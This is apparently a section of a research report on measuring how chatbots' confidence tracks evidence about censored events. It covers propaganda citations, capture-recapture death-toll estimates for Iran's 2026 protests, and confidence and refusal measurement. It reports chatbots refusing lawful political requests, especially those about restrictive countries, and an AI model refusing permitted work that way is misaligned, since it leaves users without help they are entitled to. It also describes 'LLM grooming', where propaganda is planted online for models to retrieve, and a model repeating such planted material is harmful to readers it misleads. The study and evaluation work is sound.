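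In a test by Reporters Without Borders (RSF), ChatGPT, Claude and Grok summarised articles from sanctioned Russian state-run outlets on request, while Meta AI refused. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that some chatbots did so even after reaching web pages that mentioned the sanctions. The requests named the outlets, so the test measured whether chatbots enforce sanctions. It doesn't show how often the same outlets influence answers to ordinary questions.

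Gazzetta collected 1,152 answers in one day and ran every prompt twice. Between 4% and 21% of prompts got a different rating the second time, depending on the model and search system. If an audit runs each prompt only once, chance variation can look like a difference between models.

Gazzetta also recorded who funded the cited sources. When the models searched with Exa, foreign governments funded the outlets behind 31% to 33% of each model's citations, while sources linked to Iran's government or licensed by it supplied less than 16%. The foreign-funded group includes BBC Persian and Voice of America's Persian service, so it mixes independent public broadcasters with outlets that State Media Monitor classes as state-controlled.

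The Estonian benchmark tested 60 models without web search, so its results reflect only what the models learned in training. BNN's *Pētījums* (2026), a Latvian news report on the study, says that the best models gave similar answers in all three languages. The weakest models' results varied by up to 15% between languages, and cheap and open models did much worse in Russian. The institute publishes the scores on its leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*.

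The Estonian and Iranian audits both used Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, and Claude models did well in both. Gazzetta hid the name of the model behind each answer, and disinformation experts from Propastop validated the judge in the Estonian audit. But a model can still rate answers higher when their style is like its own.

### Why the results differ

NPR and NewsGuard chose claims that NewsGuard had already investigated, so a search could often find a published correction. Nobody can fact-check an open question in the same way, such as whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers. In the Latvian audit, as many as 80% of answers to that question cited sources tied to hostile states. Chatbots may also do worse when a false claim comes from a closed country and no outsider has been able to check it.

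Every claim in NPR's test was false, so a chatbot that rejected everything would have scored 100%. A test of calibration also needs true claims, including some from state media.

The phrasing of a question can change the answer even when the topic stays the same. BNN reports that loaded questions nearly doubled the chance of a propaganda-style answer in some cases. In Gazzetta's audit, 63 of the 88 answers that followed the Iranian state's account came from prompts that adopted the state's framing. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, found a similar pattern when it asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five western European languages. Almost a fifth of all answers cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state, and the share was higher for questions biased towards Russia.

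Citing a source is also different from endorsing it. Gazzetta found that Claude often cited Iranian state documents to rebut them, which an audit that only counted citations would record as a fault. A citation does more harm when the reader can't tell whose account it is. In the Latvian audit, only 5.4% of the answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such. ChatGPT did better in an example from NPR. When asked about a petition in Taiwan, it wrote that the number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, and that no public audit supported it.

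How a study defines a state-linked source can double its result. In the Latvian audit, the most cited of these sources was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. Counting only outlets that hostile states directly own lowers the audit's Russian-language figure from 34.6% to 17.8%.

Different audits can also rank the same product differently. In Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), which put four questions containing Kremlin messages to five chatbots, Gemini cited the fewest propaganda sources. A year later, it cited the most in the Latvian audit, where such sources appeared in 57.5% of its Russian-language answers. The tests used different questions, and search systems change quickly. For example, Claude almost completely stopped citing two Russian state outlets, Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti, shortly before the Latvian election.

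### Planted propaganda or missing coverage

Russian propaganda might appear in chatbots' answers because someone planted it online for chatbots to find. EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, calls this "LLM grooming". The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of websites in many languages that the French agency Viginum exposed in February 2024. Riddle, a publication on Russian affairs, describes a 2025 investigation by the American Sunlight Project, which found that the network published about three million articles a year. The network had almost no real readers, and nearly all its content came from pro-government Russian blogs and media. The investigators concluded that its main purpose was to reach AI systems.

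Those findings are good evidence of the network's size and some evidence of its purpose, but they don't show that it works. UTS (2025) asks whether Russia is succeeding or the concern is a moral panic. A peer-reviewed analysis, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence of successful grooming in a small test. It attributes many references to Kremlin-linked sites to data voids, subjects for which searches find little credible information. If the only pages about an alleged incident are on Kremlin-linked sites, a search will return those pages even if nobody wrote them for a chatbot.

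The Latvian audit also suggests that the network matters less than openly Russian sources. The network supplied only 1% of the references to hostile sources, a far smaller share than bodies such as Russia's foreign ministry and Sputnik.

Citation counts can miss some of the network's influence. They don't measure what a model learned during training, which the Latvian researchers did not fully investigate. Since the network mostly republishes other outlets, it could also make a claim more persuasive to a model by repeating it, while the model cites the original. Schuster and colleagues' results make this plausible, but nobody has shown that it happens with the Pravda network.

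Missing coverage is also only a partial explanation. In a similar audit of Sweden's 2026 election, 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited sources linked to hostile states, compared with 0.1% in Swedish and less than 1% in Arabic and Somali. Yet Somali presumably has far less text about Swedish politics than Russian does. A shortage of good pages in a language seems to lead models to cite propaganda mainly when a state publishes heavily in that language.

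The two explanations, planted pages and missing coverage, can therefore both be true. ISD warns that hostile states may target data voids, where a few planted pages have little competition. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools present false information more often when questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce. Researchers could help separate the effects by experimenting with a controlled index. If a false claim stays in the answers after they remove the planted pages, planting wasn't necessary. If it disappears when they add a few independent reports, missing coverage was at least part of the cause.

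In a censored country, the government can suppress independent reports of an event and then publish its own account in their place, as China did after the Tibetan flood. This can shape chatbots' answers even if no official intends it to. Blocking Chinese state outlets from search results would remove the official toll, which is still useful as a minimum, without supplying the missing reports.

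## Writing test questions and settling the truth when records are suppressed

A calibration test compares a model's confidence with how often its answers are right. In a censored country, the government has often suppressed the records that would show which answers are right. Testers still need a ground truth to score answers against, and the official account is usually the easiest to find. If testers use it when a government has reported 43 deaths but 200 people died, a model that answers "43" with 95% confidence gets nearly full marks, and a model that doubts the number loses points. Models would then seem best calibrated about the countries with the most effective censors.

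Testers can instead use events whose facts came out later, and score the remaining events by a different method.

### How facts come out later

Officials may keep counts they don't publish, and some leak. In January 2026, Iran's security forces killed thousands of people during nationwide protests. Within a week, sources in the Health Ministry told a Norway-based rights group that about 3,500 people, including members of the state's forces, had died between 8 and 12 January, according to Iran Human Rights' *At Least 3,428 Protesters Killed in Iran; Serious Risk of Protester Executions*. Leaks tend to be incomplete because a ministry's records include only the deaths that hospitals and morgues reported to it. Outsiders also find it hard to tell real documents from forged ones.

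Courts and inquiries can question witnesses and compare their accounts, but they are slow and count only what they can document. Amnesty International's *Iran* (2026) came out four years after Iran's 2022 protests began. It covers 377 protesters and bystanders who died, fewer than the 551 deaths Iran Human Rights had counted. A name's absence from such a list is therefore weak evidence that the person survived. Governments can also withhold evidence. Iran has never let the UN's investigators into the country, and it answered only 12 of their 44 requests for information, without providing the underlying records, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026).

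Satellite images can show burnt houses, fresh graves and sometimes bodies. After Sudanese paramilitaries captured the city of El Fasher in October 2025, researchers at Yale found patches of discoloured ground and objects the size of human bodies in images of the city. The images were strong evidence of mass killing but poor evidence of the death toll, since they don't show the inside of buildings. The Washington Examiner's *Iran may have killed over 30,000 protesters in two days* mentions an estimate of more than 60,000 dead in El Fasher and adds that nobody has a reliable count.

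Excess deaths are the deaths in a period beyond the number expected from earlier years. China's government reported about 60,000 Covid deaths in hospitals in the five weeks after it abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December 2022. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle estimated 1.87 million excess deaths over two months, with a range from 0.7 to 4.4 million. They had to extrapolate from university obituaries and internet searches, so the range is wide. Excess deaths also include people who died of other causes because hospitals were full. The method would miss a massacre of fifty people in a province where several hundred die every week.

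Statisticians can also estimate how many victims are missing from every list by measuring how much the lists overlap. Peru's truth commission had the names of about 24,000 people who died or disappeared in the country's internal conflict between 1980 and 2000, and it estimated the total at about 69,000. In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendón reanalysed the data and estimated about 48,000. Two competent analyses of the same lists can differ that much because the method depends on an assumption that is hard to check.

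### Estimating deaths from overlapping lists

The calculation used earlier for two lists of attacks also works for victims. Suppose one group has the names of 100 victims, another has 80, and 20 names are on both lists:

estimated total = names on list A × names on list B / names on both = 100 × 80 / 20 = 400

The lists together name 160 different people, so the estimate implies another 240 whom neither group found. Because the lists are short, chance alone puts the 95% range for the total at roughly 260 to 510.

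The assumption is that being on one list makes a victim no more or less likely to be on the other. This often fails even if neither group copies from the other. Suppose 200 of the 400 victims died in a city, the other 200 died in villages, and both groups work mainly in the city.

| | Deaths | On list A | On list B | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 200 | 80 | 60 | 24 | 200 |
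| Villages | 200 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 200 |
| Pooled | 400 | 100 | 80 | 26 | 308 |

The pooled estimate is almost a quarter too low, because both groups reach the same kind of victim and so overlap more than they would by chance. Estimating the city and the villages separately removes the error if both groups assign each victim to a place in the same way, which they may not do. Hands Off Cain's *IRAN* (2026) describes 330 victims identified in Tehran Province, at least 170 of them originally from other provinces.

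If the groups divide the work between them, their lists overlap less than they would by chance and the estimate is too high. Missed matches have the same effect. If different spellings hide 5 of the 20 shared names, the estimate rises from 400 to 533.

Two Kurdish rights groups published lists of Kurdish victims after the Iranian protests. Hengaw's *Identities of 257 Kurdish protesters killed during the December protests confirmed* (2026) came out on 6 February, and KHRN (2026) listed 240 six days later. If 200 names were on both lists, the formula would give 308 deaths. The true number would probably be higher, because the two groups are likely to hear from many of the same families.

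Another pair of Iranian lists shows how badly the formula can fail. Iran International's *Thousands of protest deaths missing from Iran's official tally* (2026) compares the government's list of 2,986 names with the London-based opposition broadcaster's own list of 6,634, and reports that fewer than 100 names are on both. The formula would then give more than 198,000 deaths, over five times the broadcaster's own highest estimate. Either the lists cover different kinds of victim or the matching missed many shared names. Matching would have been difficult because, according to Briefly's *Questions after Iran's government releases victim list in protest killings*, the official list has each person's name, father's first name and part of an identity number, but not where or when the person died.

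With only two lists, A and B, an analyst can't tell from the data whether they are dependent. A third list, C, helps because the analyst knows which people on it are also on A, B, both or neither, and can check whether those on A are unusually likely to be on B. But no number of lists will reveal people whom all of them miss for the same reason, such as victims whose families are too frightened to talk to anyone.

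### Rules for a fair set of questions

Test questions should be ones that later evidence could settle, such as "Did more than 3,000 people die in Iran's protests between 28 December 2025 and 15 February 2026?" rather than "How bad was the crackdown?" Testers should also use separate questions for what a government announced and what happened.

The test set needs official accounts that later evidence confirmed as well as ones it overturned. Otherwise a model could do well by rejecting everything, as it could on NPR's test of false claims. Iran provides both kinds. On 25 January, the commander of the police special forces said that police had used no firearms against protesters, but witnesses and verified videos contradict this. A month later, a missile hit a school in Minab. Early reports of over 165 dead, mostly schoolgirls, suited a government at war with the United States, so a model that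 distrusts everything Tehran would like people to believe would wrongly reject them. The UN's investigators later found that American missiles had killed more than 150 people there, about 120 of them children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

If half the accounts in a test are true, a model that gives them all the same probability can't get a Brier score better than 0.25. But an even split can distort measured calibration. Suppose a certain kind of official statement is true 90% of the time, and a model gives each one a 90% probability. The model is perfectly calibrated in the world but looks 40 points overconfident on the test. The tester can correct for this by giving each confirmed account a weight of 1.8 (0.9/0.5) and each overturned one a weight of 0.2 (0.1/0.5). Since nobody knows the true share exactly, the tester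 should try several values. The AUROC, here the chance that a model rates a confirmed account as more probable than an overturned one, doesn't depend on the share of true accounts in the test.

Questions about different countries should match in type, date and prominence. Comparing Norwegian election results with Iranian death tolls would mostly show that death tolls are harder to answer questions about. Prominence is the hardest to match because censorship reduces coverage, so an Iranian event with as many articles as a Norwegian one was probably much larger. Matching events by number of articles therefore removes part of the effect being tested, while matching them by size leaves differences in coverage in place. A careful tester matches both ways and reports both results.

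Events after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training text ends, belong in a separate group, because the model can get information about them only through retrieval. For censored events, test writers need to record both when the event happened and when the truth came out. If a model's training text ended in late January 2026, it could have included Iran's official toll but not the longer lists of names that rights groups published later. The model's confidence should reflect what was known by its cutoff.

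### TiEBe as a starting point

Testers can start from an existing question set. In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) built a set of questions about events in 22 countries, plus a "World" category, from 2015 to April 2025. They took events from Wikipedia's yearly summaries and downloaded the news articles cited there. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then wrote a question and answer from each article. The set has 17,370 questions in English and 6,076 translations into local languages.

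Nine models answered the questions without retrieval. For 12 of the 22 countries, their accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States. Accuracy was generally higher for countries with higher GDP. Asking the questions in the local language made little difference for most countries, but it made a large difference for Amharic, spoken in Ethiopia, and Tok Pisin, spoken in Papua New Guinea.

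TiEBe also shows why training cutoffs matter. GPT-4.1 led GPT-4o by 14 points on the whole set but by only 2 points on events before 2023, because its training text was more recent. Events from 2023 to 2025 account for 78% of the questions about the Democratic Republic of Congo and 31% of those about the United States, so pooling the years understates how well models do on the Congolese events they could have learned about.

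TiEBe has several gaps as a test of confidence under censorship, though. It doesn't measure models' confidence or grade the evidence behind each answer. Its answers come from the cited articles, so if an article repeats a false government statement, a model that repeats it is marked correct. It covers China, Russia, Turkey and Ethiopia, but not Iran. Almeida and colleagues also couldn't retrieve sources for about one in six of the 21,000 events they collected, because pages had disappeared or blocked downloading. In a censored country, the missing pages may be the ones that contradicted the government.

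The marking also needs checking. DeepSeek-V3 marked the models' replies, and on a sample of 200 its marks differed from a human marker's 11.5% of the time. It accepted 53% of the replies, compared with the human's 58.5%. Marking that strict would add 5.5 points to every model's confidence gap, and more in any language where the marking is stricter.

A tester could adapt TiEBe by keeping its method of finding events and asking the model for a probability with each answer. Each event would also need the evidence score described earlier, the source of the accepted answer and the date when that answer became known.

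### Scoring answers that nobody has settled

Some questions will have no agreed answer at the time of the test. For these, the tester can estimate the probability q that a claim is true and use it to compute the model's expected score. Dropping these questions would remove the cases with the worst evidence, and marking the official account as right would bring back the original problem.

If the model gives the claim a probability of p, the formula from the first section applies:

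expected score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Take a claim with a 70% chance of being true.

| Model's probability p | (p − q)² | q(1 − q) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0625 | 0.21 | 0.2725 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The 0.0625 is the penalty for being too sure. Comparisons between countries should use only this penalty, because the 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the question itself.

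Nobody knows q exactly either, but a range may be enough to compare the models. The model closer to q has the better expected score, so 0.70 beats 0.95 whenever q is below their midpoint, 0.825. If informed people could defend any q from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.70 has the better expected score across the whole range. If they could defend any q from 0.5 to 0.95, we can't use the question to rank the two models.

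As with the evidence scores, at least two people should estimate q separately and in advance, using the likelihood ratios described earlier. A model's score then measures agreement with those people's reading of the evidence, so it belongs in a separate column from scores on questions with known answers. If the truth comes out later, the tester can score both the models and the people's estimates against it.

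### Events that stay hidden

Test questions with well-established answers can still give a misleading measure of calibration, because the events whose truth has emerged may differ from those still hidden. For example, a government might issue 100 denials of killings by its soldiers, 60 of them true and 40 false. Videos and defectors expose 20 of the false denials, but investigators confirm only 5 of the true ones because it is harder to prove that nothing happened. Of the 25 denials with a known answer, 80% are false, compared with 40% of all 100. A model that gave every denial a 60% chance of being true would be perfectly calibrated over the 100 but would look 40 points overconfident on the 25.

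Exposed events are probably also larger, closer to cities and better connected to people abroad, like the attacks that reach conflict databases. Even those connections don't guarantee a record. KHRN reports that Iranian security bodies threatened relatives abroad who spoke about deaths to the media or rights groups, as well as their families in Iran. Kurdish victims had at least two organisations looking specifically for them, which other victims may not have had.

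A tester can reduce selection bias by writing questions about every event of a given type as it happens, before anyone knows which ones evidence will settle. The tester can then report the share that remains unsettled as part of the result. Archives opened after a government falls can also help settle obscure cases as well as famous ones, although departing officials tend to burn the most incriminating files first.

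Where neither is possible, evaluators can calculate how much the hidden cases could change the result. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a mean confidence of 85%, and 60 of them have known answers, of which it got 48 right. If it got the other 40 all wrong, its accuracy is 48%. If it got them all right, its accuracy is 88%. Its confidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is therefore between −3 and +37 points. Reporting only the 60 questions with known answers would give a gap of about +5 and hide this uncertainty.

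### The death toll of Iran's protests in January 2026

The Iranian protests began on 28 December 2025 over the economy and spread to all 31 provinces. The rights group Iran Human Rights had counted 45 dead protesters by 7 January. On the evening of 8 January, the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines, and according to credible reports, killings rose sharply soon afterwards. Most of the figures below therefore cover 8 and 9 January, when people inside Iran could hardly communicate with each other or with anyone abroad. Iran Human Rights and HRANA, a US-based rights group, counted individual cases, while others worked from hospital totals or leaked reports.

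| Date in 2026 | Source | Deaths | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Iran International | At least 12,000 | Government sources, witnesses and hospital data |
| 14 January | Iran Human Rights | At least 3,428 protesters | Its own checks or two independent sources, in 15 provinces |
| 18 January | An Iranian official, to Reuters | Over 5,000 | Unpublished government estimate |
| 21 January | Iranian government | 3,117 | Announced total, including security forces |
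| 25 January | A doctors' network, in Time magazine | 30,304 | Hospital records for 8 and 9 January |
| 25 January | Iran International | Over 36,500 | Report attributed to the Revolutionary Guards' intelligence arm |
| 1 February | Iranian government | 2,986 names | Forensic records checked against the civil registry |
| 23 February | HRANA | 7,007 | Named cases, with 11,744 more under review |
| 17 September | Iran Human Rights | 4,219 | Named cases, as a minimum |

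The official death toll of 3,117 is an admission, so it is most useful as a minimum. NIAC's *Iran Publishes Names of Protest Victims* explains that the government left 131 cases off its list because of unidentified bodies or discrepancies in the registry. Iran Human Rights later found that the list was missing 47 people whom local governors' offices or state media had named as dead. Those 47 could be among the 131, so their absence shows that the list is incomplete but doesn't disprove the total.

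Iran Human Rights' first count may share a source with the official count it seems to support. The Health Ministry sources had given about 3,500 deaths. Subtracting the 121 members of state forces whose deaths state media had reported leaves 3,379, and adding the 45 protesters counted by 7 January gives 3,424, four fewer than the group's 3,428. The group therefore probably relied heavily on government records, though it also cites hospital and morgue documents. Iran Human Rights' *Documented Figures Far Below Reality of Protester Killings* (2026) explains that the group stopped issuing daily figures on 19 January because the shutdown kept it from confirming deaths through two independent sources.

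Several of the highest figures also share an origin, so they are closer to one source than to three. A document from the Iran Novin Party, an opposition party, gives 25,654 deaths in major cities and 4,650 reported elsewhere, which add up to the 30,304 that Time published. The party then replaced the 4,650 with a smaller estimate of 2,506, or 30% of its figure for Tehran, and divided the new total by 0.85 to allow for deaths its sources had missed. This gave 33,130. The party calls the result a lower bound, but the 30% and the 0.85 are assumptions that could be too high or too low.

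Outsiders have not been able to check the hospital tallies. The Jerusalem Post quotes Paul Spiegel of Johns Hopkins University, who praised the doctors' quick work under dangerous conditions but warned that intimidation, disrupted record-keeping and separate military hospitals could distort the totals. Zeteo's *Where Did the 40,000 Iran Protests Death Toll Number Come From?* calls the claims of 30,000 to 40,000 deaths unproven and argues that they drew attention away from the slower work of HRANA and Iran Human Rights.

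The two groups' lists of names also differ. HRANA's covers deaths up to 15 February and includes 207 members of the security forces, according to AvaToday. Iran Human Rights' list came out seven months later but is 40% shorter, partly because the group set aside 324 cases that only one unofficial source had reported, according to Gooya News' Persian-language report *سازمان حقوق بشر ایران فهرست بیش از ۴۲۰۰ کشتهٔ اعتراضات دی‌ماه را* (2026). Yet the shorter list has more children, 281 compared with HRANA's 236. Either HRANA missed some of these children, or it listed them without knowing their ages. If it missed some, even the longer list is incomplete.

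The headline of Middle East Monitor's *Rights group names 4,219 killed in Iran protests* (2026) describes the new figure as a tenth of those cited before the US-Israeli war on Iran. A count of named victims can't refute an estimate of all victims, because the two measure different things, but it does affect how likely the estimate is to be right. If 30,000 people had died, Iran Human Rights would have identified only one in seven after eight months. In Peru, lists of named victims held about a third of the truth commission's estimated total. Threats against families could explain such a low share in Iran, but a smaller toll would explain it more easily.

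To judge a model fairly, a tester needs the range of estimates that were defensible when the model's training ended or when it searched for information. The ranges below are judgements, with lower ends based on the most cautious evidence available at each date and upper ends based on less certain reports.

| Date in 2026 | Defensible range | Basis for the lower end | Basis for the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
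| 10 January | 200 to 6,000 | Reports of at least 217 dead in Tehran | Three times Iran International's early figure of 2,000 |
| 14 January | 3,000 to 12,000 | Iran Human Rights' count, rounded down | Iran International's estimate |
| 25 January | 3,100 to 16,000 | Official admission | Three times HRANA's count of 5,200 |
| 23 February | 3,100 to 19,000 | Official admission | HRANA's named cases plus all those under review |
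| December | 4,200 to 19,000 | Iran Human Rights' named list | Same as in February |

The factor of three comes from a New York Times report of 25 January, which Rabbani quotes in *A further note on Iranian casualty statistics*. Both rights groups had said their numbers could turn out to be two or three times as large. HRANA's 7,007 named cases make a toll in the lowest part of the current range unlikely. Tolls above 19,000 remain possible, and a probability of about 10% would be reasonable. A model that ruled them out or treated them as established would be hard to defend.

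This one event can supply several test questions. It is settled that the government announced 3,117 deaths, and a model can be almost certain of it. It is also settled that more than 3,000 people died, since even the government says so. It is not settled whether more than 10,000 died, and a tester might defend any q from about 0.3 to 0.6. On that question, a model that gave "yes" a 5% chance would incur a penalty of between 0.06 and 0.30, while one that gave it a 45% chance would incur at most about 0.02.

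## Testing whether stated confidence follows the evidence

Once a tester has scored the evidence behind a set of questions, they can ask a model those questions and check whether its confidence falls as the evidence gets worse. The result depends partly on how the tester measures confidence and what counts as an answer. Confidence can also fall because the questions are harder, so the test has to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of worse evidence.

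### Five ways to measure confidence

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for the probability that its answer is right. Any chatbot can give this number and users can read it, but the numbers are coarse. On one of the question sets that Michael and colleagues used, ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of replies. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did so in 61.1%. A model that rounds to the nearest 5% would report both 84% and 87% as 85%, so small differences in confidence may appear only in averages over many questions.

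The layout of the prompt also affects the confidence a model states. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports that six open-weight models stated confidence 18 percentage points higher on average when an answer was presented as their own reply than when the same answer was presented as a user's suggestion. A tester should therefore use one layout throughout, so that this bias affects every group of questions similarly.

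The tester can also measure confidence from a model's wording, either by having it choose from a fixed scale from "very low" to "very high" or by classifying phrases such as "I think" and "I'm certain". Such phrases are hard to compare across languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted models to include them in answers to exam questions, then had people rate the certainty of GPT-4o's phrases. In Japanese, 59% of the phrases expressed weak certainty, while 80% in Mandarin and 42% in English expressed strong certainty. These differences match how people usually write in those languages, so a Mandarin answer may sound surer than a Japanese one even if the evidence is the same.

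Token probabilities avoid both rounding and differences in phrasing. If a question has four options, the tester reads the probability the model computed for each option's letter. Open-ended answers are harder to score this way, because a model may split its probability between "43", "forty-three" and "at least 43". Reasoning also interferes because, as Michael and colleagues point out, a model that has just written that the answer should be C will give the letter C a very high probability. Some developers don't release these probabilities. The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot can also distort them. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' six models, this training raised the average calibration error from about 0.06 to 0.19, and laying out the prompt as a chat raised it further, to 0.22.

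Another method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and use the share of matching answers as its confidence, so seven matching answers out of ten means 70%. The tester can also ask in several languages and count matches across them.

The method used to measure confidence can change the comparison between groups. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared methods on exam questions in 16 African languages and English. In the African languages, calibration error was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities, while in English the two methods were about equal. The difference between the African languages and English was therefore larger when measured by stated confidence. A test of what readers see should use stated confidence as the main measure and at least one other method as a check.

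### When every answer repeats one government

Agreement measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, which can result from repetition in its sources. Suppose someone asks a chatbot with retrieval ten times for the 2026 flood's death toll in Tibet and ten times for its toll in Nepal. Nearly every page about Tibet repeats the official figure, so all ten answers are "43". The pages about Nepal were published on different days as the count rose, so only four of the ten answers match. Agreement is therefore higher for the toll that no outsider could verify (100%) than for the one reporters could test (40%).

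Ten answers from the same model, like ten reprints of the same news dispatch, are not independent evidence. Grimbly found that sampling 40 answers instead of 10 improved discrimination by at most 0.024 AUROC.

Asking the same question in other languages helps only if the text in those languages comes from other sources. Chinese state media publish in many languages, so matching answers in Chinese, English and French may all come from one announcement. Disagreement is more informative, because it shows that the answer depends on the language. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives an example from Waight and colleagues' research. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it replied that this depends on the definition of democracy.

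Shared mistakes can also come from sources other than a government. *Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives* (2025) tested older models on North Korea in English, Chinese and Korean, scoring accuracy and consistency separately. False stories about the deaths of three prominent North Koreans persisted in the answers, even though they were among the best-known cases of misinformation about the country. A tester should therefore check agreement among answers against the truth, like any other measure of confidence, and never use it to decide what is true.

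### Refusing and being unsure

A model may give no answer because it lacks the information, or because its developer's training or filters stop it from discussing the subject. Only the first kind of non-answer is evidence about the model's uncertainty. The replies below are about the toll in Tibet.

| Reply | Type | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "43, with 90% confidence" | Answer | Score accuracy and confidence |
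| "I don't know" | Admission of ignorance | Count separately |
| "I can't discuss this topic" | Refusal | Count separately |
| "Please consult official channels" | Deflection | Count separately |
| "There are no reports of any deaths" | Answer | Mark as wrong |

*KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025), a set of 938 questions about Korean culture, similarly marks a model wrong for falsely claiming that no record exists, but puts admissions of ignorance in a separate category. It measures calibration only on the questions a model attempted. Gemma 3 27B attempted nearly all 938 and got 28.3% right, with a calibration error of 0.70, so its mean confidence was probably about 98%.

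Leaving out unanswered questions is reasonable, but it can make a model that refuses often look better calibrated. Suppose a model would answer 100 questions about a closed country with 85% confidence and get 65 right, a gap of 20 points. If it refuses 30 of them, including 20 that it would have got wrong, it gets 55 of the remaining 70 right. The gap falls to about 6 points, although its answers have not improved. Testers should therefore report the share of questions answered alongside every confidence gap.

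Refusals vary with the country a request is about. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, reports a March 2026 test of ten models. The test used seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions. Five of these actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and the other five were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US. The researchers sent every request in English from Australia, repeated each one five times and collected 13,524 responses.

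| Request | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Write a critical flyer or poem | 14% | 34% |
| Give a yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justify or satirise violence | 94% | 92% |

The difference in refusal rates for critical material varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of these requests about permissive jurisdictions and 59% about restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, and Grok 4 Fast refused none. (The report's text and its table on Taiwan give conflicting rates for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models.) Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its strong protections for speech, so the strictness of local law doesn't explain every refusal.

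These results don't measure how confident the models were, because the requests were for flyers, poems, opinions and arguments rather than facts, and none asked for a probability. The Oversight Board also counted a balanced reply without a clear yes or no as a refusal. That makes sense for its purpose, but a calibration test would have to separate such replies from refusals, because some may express real uncertainty. The reasons models gave for refusing don't help measure confidence either, since some models cited a rule against criticising any world leader, then wrote the same kind of flyer about another leader.

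Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of the country more cleanly by using requests that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Each request concerned lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition, and had versions set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place.

| Models | Refused, China | Refused, foreign democracy | Refused, invented place |
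|---|---|---|---|
| Four developed in China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four developed in the US | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

For the Chinese-developed models, changing the setting from a foreign democracy to China raised the refusal rate by about 62 percentage points. General caution can't explain that difference, because the same models received the same requests in both settings. The models also refused more often when a request would help people act together, even in support of the government. The experiment doesn't show whether Chinese regulation, training text or something else caused the pattern.

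A model can refuse to help with a request even when it can interpret the subject accurately. When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese-developed models to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four completed the task. Those three correctly recognised criticism that didn't involve organising 95.2% of the time.

These models refused less often in Chinese than in English but deflected more often. Deflections made up 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. A tester who counted only explicit refusals would overestimate how often the models helped.

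To test confidence with the same design, testers could show a model an invented report in which officials deny that soldiers killed anyone, ask how likely the denial is to be true, and then repeat the test with only the country changed. A model that takes censorship into account should give a lower probability where the press couldn't have exposed a false denial.

### Setting up the test

With answers and refusals separated, the main test has five steps.

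1. Sort the questions into groups by evidence score, such as 0 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 10.
2. Put each question to the model several times in new conversations, with the same instructions and no mention of censorship.
3. In each group, calculate the share of questions answered, accuracy, mean confidence, the confidence gap and discrimination.
4. Repeat the comparison with questions of matched difficulty.
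5. Use regression to estimate how the gap changes with press freedom when other factors stay fixed.

If the model's confidence follows the evidence, mean confidence should fall with accuracy, and the gap should stay near zero in every group.

For the regression, each answer has its own gap, which is the stated confidence minus 1 if the answer is right or minus 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with 90% confidence has a gap of −0.1 if right and +0.9 if wrong. The regression then fits this equation:

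gap = a + b × press freedom + c × language + d × wealth + e × coverage + f × difficulty

Here, wealth might be measured by GDP per person, coverage by the number of articles about the event, and difficulty by the share of other models that answer wrongly. Language would need one term for each language in the test. The coefficient b is the change in the gap for each additional point on RSF's index. If b were −0.002, a score 10 points lower would go with a gap 2 percentage points larger. Norway and China are about 79 points apart on the index, so their gaps would differ by about 16 percentage points.

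The controls matter because many countries with little press freedom are also poor or use languages with little text online. The test should include rich countries with censored media and poor countries with a free press, or the regression can't separate the effect of wealth from that of press freedom.

Controlling for coverage, for example by matching events on number of articles, can remove part of the effect of censorship, so the tester should run the regression with and without that control and report both values of b.

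The number of countries also limits the test, because four thousand questions about 40 countries still provide only 40 press freedom scores for a given year. The margin of error for b has to allow for this, usually by treating each country's questions as one cluster. Otherwise, a few unusual countries could make a chance pattern look well established.

A second regression can use the event's evidence score instead of the country's press freedom score. If the evidence score predicts the gap between confidence and accuracy better, conditions around each event matter more than the country's general record. A third regression can predict confidence and accuracy separately to show which of the two changes the gap.

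### A worked example

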